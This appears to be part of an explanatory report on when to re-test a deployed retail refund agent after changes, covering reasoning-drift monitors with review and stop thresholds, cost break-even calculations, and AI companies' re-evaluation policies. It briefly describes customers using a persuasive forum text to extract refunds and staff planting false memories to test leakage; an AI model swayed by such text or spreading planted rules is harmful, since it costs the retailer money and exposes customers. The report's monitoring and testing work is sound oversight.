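A drift alarm could lead staff to review the agent or to stop it, and stopping it would take far more staff time. If reviewing a conversation takes three minutes, a sample of 50 takes two and a half hours. Stopping the agent for a day would send 20,000 conversations to staff, or 1,000 hours of work at the same speed. The retailer can therefore tolerate far more false alarms that lead to a review than ones that stop the agent.

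Narayanan and Nagaraj propose separate thresholds for the two actions. Their monitor turns an agent's written reasoning into vectors and averages them. If $g$ is the average from approved runs and $p$ is the average from recent ones, the drift is

$$D = 1 - \frac{g \cdot p}{\lVert g \rVert\,\lVert p \rVert}$$

Software sets a threshold $\delta$ that a stable agent would exceed in, say, 5% of checks. If $D$ is between $\delta$ and $1.5\delta$, a person reviews a sample while the agent keeps working. If $D$ rises above $1.5\delta$, or stays above $\delta$ past a deadline, the agent stops until it passes a full validation.

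A common shortcut sets the threshold too low. With 500 approved runs and 100 recent ones, the random variation in $D$ is proportional to $1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012$. The shortcut estimates this variation by splitting the approved runs into two halves of 250, which gives only $1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008$. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, the shortcut flagged stable agents in the highest risk tier about 90% of the time instead of 5%. Matching the sample sizes fixed this, and the monitor then separated ten stable agents from seven that had drifted.

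The vectors were synthetic and the drift was large, so the simulation is weak evidence about real agents. Monitoring an agent's reasoning could reveal that it still approves 73% of credit applications but for different reasons, though Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning does not always produce its answer. The retailer could instead apply the same two stages to pass rates and tool calls, which it already measures.

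### When the full suite pays for itself

Staff rarely know how likely an edit is to cause a regression. They can, however, calculate how likely it would have to be for the full suite to be worth its cost. Suppose that:

- the suite costs $C = \$500$, including about $210 to run 1,396 conversations on each of three versions
- it catches a share $d = 80\%$ of edits that cause a 3-point fall
- it wrongly stops a share $f = 5\%$ of harmless edits, and each such delay costs $F = \$4{,}000$ in lost benefits
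- a regression that it misses costs $L = \$140{,}000$, because the agent makes 3,500 wrong refunds of $40 before a drift alarm.

If $q$ is the chance that an edit causes such a regression, the expected cost without the suite is $qL$. With the suite it is

$$C + (1-q)fF + q(1-d)L$$

The two are equal when

$$q = \frac{C + fF}{dL + fF} = \frac{700}{112{,}200} \approx 0.6\%$$

The suite is therefore worth running if at least one edit in 160 would cause a 3-point fall. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

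| Assumption | Break-even chance of a regression |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.6% |
| The suite catches only half of regressions | 1.0% |
| The suite costs $2,000 | 2.0% |
| Delaying a useful edit costs $40,000 | 2.2% |
| A canary release reduces the average loss to $30,000 | 2.9% |
| The edit affects 1% of conversations, so the loss is $1,400 | 53% |

The size of the loss matters most, and it depends on how far the change reaches and how easily it can be reversed. For an edit to the system prompt, running the suite is probably worthwhile under any of the first five assumptions. Nobody has good figures for how often prompt edits cause a fall this large, but in the study of open-source projects described earlier, three of the seven changes that researchers could test did not have the intended effect. For an edit to one help page, targeted tests make more sense, though the last row may understate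 the loss because a fault in one topic can go unnoticed for longer.

The retailer should not use this calculation to decide whether to test for leaked addresses or unlawful discrimination. It cannot sensibly put a price on those harms, so the rule requires a safety evaluation for changes that could cause them, regardless of cost.

### Ten decisions for the refund agent

| Event | Trigger | Deciding feature | Response |
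|---|---|---|---|
| An author corrects a spelling mistake on the kettle page | Named component | It affects one topic and is easy to undo | Targeted tests |
| The refunds manager corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt | Named component | It reaches every conversation | Full suite, together with the next edit |
| The payment supplier rewords the refund tool's description | Named component | It may change when the agent pays | Full suite |
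| The retailer lowers the limit for refunds without staff approval from $200 to $100 | Named component | It removes a permission | Targeted tests, afterwards if urgent |
| The retailer raises that limit to $500 | Named component | It adds spending authority | New safety evaluation |
| The retailer adopts the supplier's updated model | Named component | The old evidence came from different weights | New safety evaluation |
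| The retailer adds a memory that all customers' conversations share | Named component | It opens a path between customers | New safety evaluation |
| Refunds rise from 30% to 32% of conversations for no known reason | Measured shift | The cause is unknown | Targeted tests, then the full suite if the agent has changed |
| Authors make the 500th page edit since the last full suite | Accumulation | Nobody has tested the edits together | Full suite |
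| Six months pass since the last safety evaluation | Elapsed time | Attacks may have improved | New safety evaluation |

Fixing a spelling mistake in the system prompt is probably harmless, but customers never see the mistake, so the retailer loses almost nothing by holding the fix until the next edit and testing both together.

The refund limit shows why a pass rate is not enough. Raising it may leave every decision in the regression suite unchanged, but each wrong decision can now cost more. If 500 customers used a persuasive text from a forum in one day, the most they could take without staff approval would rise from about $100,000 to $250,000. The safety evaluation should therefore include attempts to obtain large refunds. Lowering the limit reduces the possible loss at once, so in an emergency staff can lower it first and check afterwards that the agent hands larger requests over properly.

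For a model update, Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent immediately, with no exceptions for agents in the two highest of their three risk tiers. Murphy (2026) reports in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* that IT leaders also urge companies to retest when models change. If the retailer has pinned the old version, it can keep the agent running on it during the tests. Otherwise, it must either suspend the agent or let customers use a model that nobody has evaluated for this purpose.

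To test the shared memory, staff could plant an invented address in one customer's conversation and check whether the agent reveals it to another customer. They should also plant a false refund rule and see how far it spreads. The existing regression suite would miss both problems if each test account starts with a separate memory.

### What AI companies' published triggers cover

Companies that build the most capable models have published their own rules for re-evaluating them, mostly for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compared 12 companies' policies and found that nine covered when or how often to evaluate.

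Most of these triggers concern what a model can do, rather than which component has changed. Google DeepMind decides whether a later version needs another full assessment by asking whether it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and whether that could undermine the company's case that the risks are acceptable. It looks for such gains after each round of further training, starting with easily gathered evidence such as general benchmark results. It also sets alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability between full assessments.

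Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, relies more on the calendar. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. These timing rules refer to models, not prompts or tools. However, Anthropic commits to maintaining the safeguards described in a risk report or reporting noteworthy changes, which could include changes to a prompt that serves as a safeguard.

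OpenAI comes closer to treating tools and other parts of the harness as triggers. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. It also covers "significant new features" that make an existing safety report no longer reasonably applicable. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. For models under the EU AI Act, it gives riskier integrations and serious incidents as examples of what could lead to a new risk assessment. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

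None of these triggers explicitly covers an edit to a system prompt or a change in retrieved text. Such an edit could still count if it increased the risk enough, but the threshold is very high. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A prompt that made the refund agent pay every request would cause far less harm than that.

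Yet the companies' system cards, their published reports on model capabilities and safety, show that a model's safety can depend on its prompt. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely dealt with these and some child safety problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. A retailer that builds an agent on the same model with a different prompt can't assume the same protection. Removing those instructions from claude.ai would also remove part of the basis for the reported safety.

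A new product can also change how people use an existing model. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that use GPT-6 Astra, to the model's system card. A week earlier, it had updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions. The retailer should likewise rerun its original baseline whenever it changes its tests, since scores from different tests are not comparable.

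Anthropic's rule for Claude Code is a better example for the retailer to follow. It requires broad evaluations for every system prompt change, even one that has no effect on catastrophic risk. Anthropic can use different triggers for these evaluations and its catastrophic-risk evaluations because it is looking for different harms in each. A retailer that copied only the catastrophic-risk policies would miss most of the ways its agent could get worse.

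### Stopping useful fixes and missing interactions

Broad triggers can delay useful fixes and make the tests worse. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required evaluations every three months. One round finished three days late, and Anthropic (2026) says the delay allowed better tests. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Refusing all updates isn't a solution either. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that a system that never changes becomes less suitable as its surroundings change.

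Most edits should trigger a small set of tests rather than the full suite. For the refund agent, writers make about 1,200 page edits a month, and running the full suite for each would cost $600,000. Testing the old and new versions with 50 targeted questions costs about $5 an edit, or $6,000 a month. Four full suites for weekly prompt edits add $2,000. Staff should also be able to restore an approved baseline without waiting for the suite, so that testing never delays the removal of a harmful edit.

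Narrow triggers can miss changes that are harmless alone but harmful in combination. Anthropic said that Claude Code's length limit reduced coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". The bug that discarded old reasoning arose from the interaction between Claude Code's context handling, the API, and the model's extended reasoning.

Twenty edits can form 190 pairs and more than a million larger combinations, too many to test, but customers use only the combination that is live. Suppose one edit tells the refund agent to trust customers' descriptions of faults, and a later one stops it from asking for a photograph. Staff can detect the combined effect if they run the full suite on the whole agent after the second edit, but not if they test only whether the agent has stopped asking for photographs.

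A broad trigger can't make up for narrow tests, such as those that missed the effect of the length limit. Anthropic now also tells its developers to limit an edit meant for one model to that model, because the same words can affect another model differently.

Reviewers also need to see the components around a change. Anthropic later had two of its models review the code changes behind the reasoning bug. With access to the related code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. The test was retrospective and covered only one bug, but Anthropic is now giving its automated reviewer access to more of the surrounding code.
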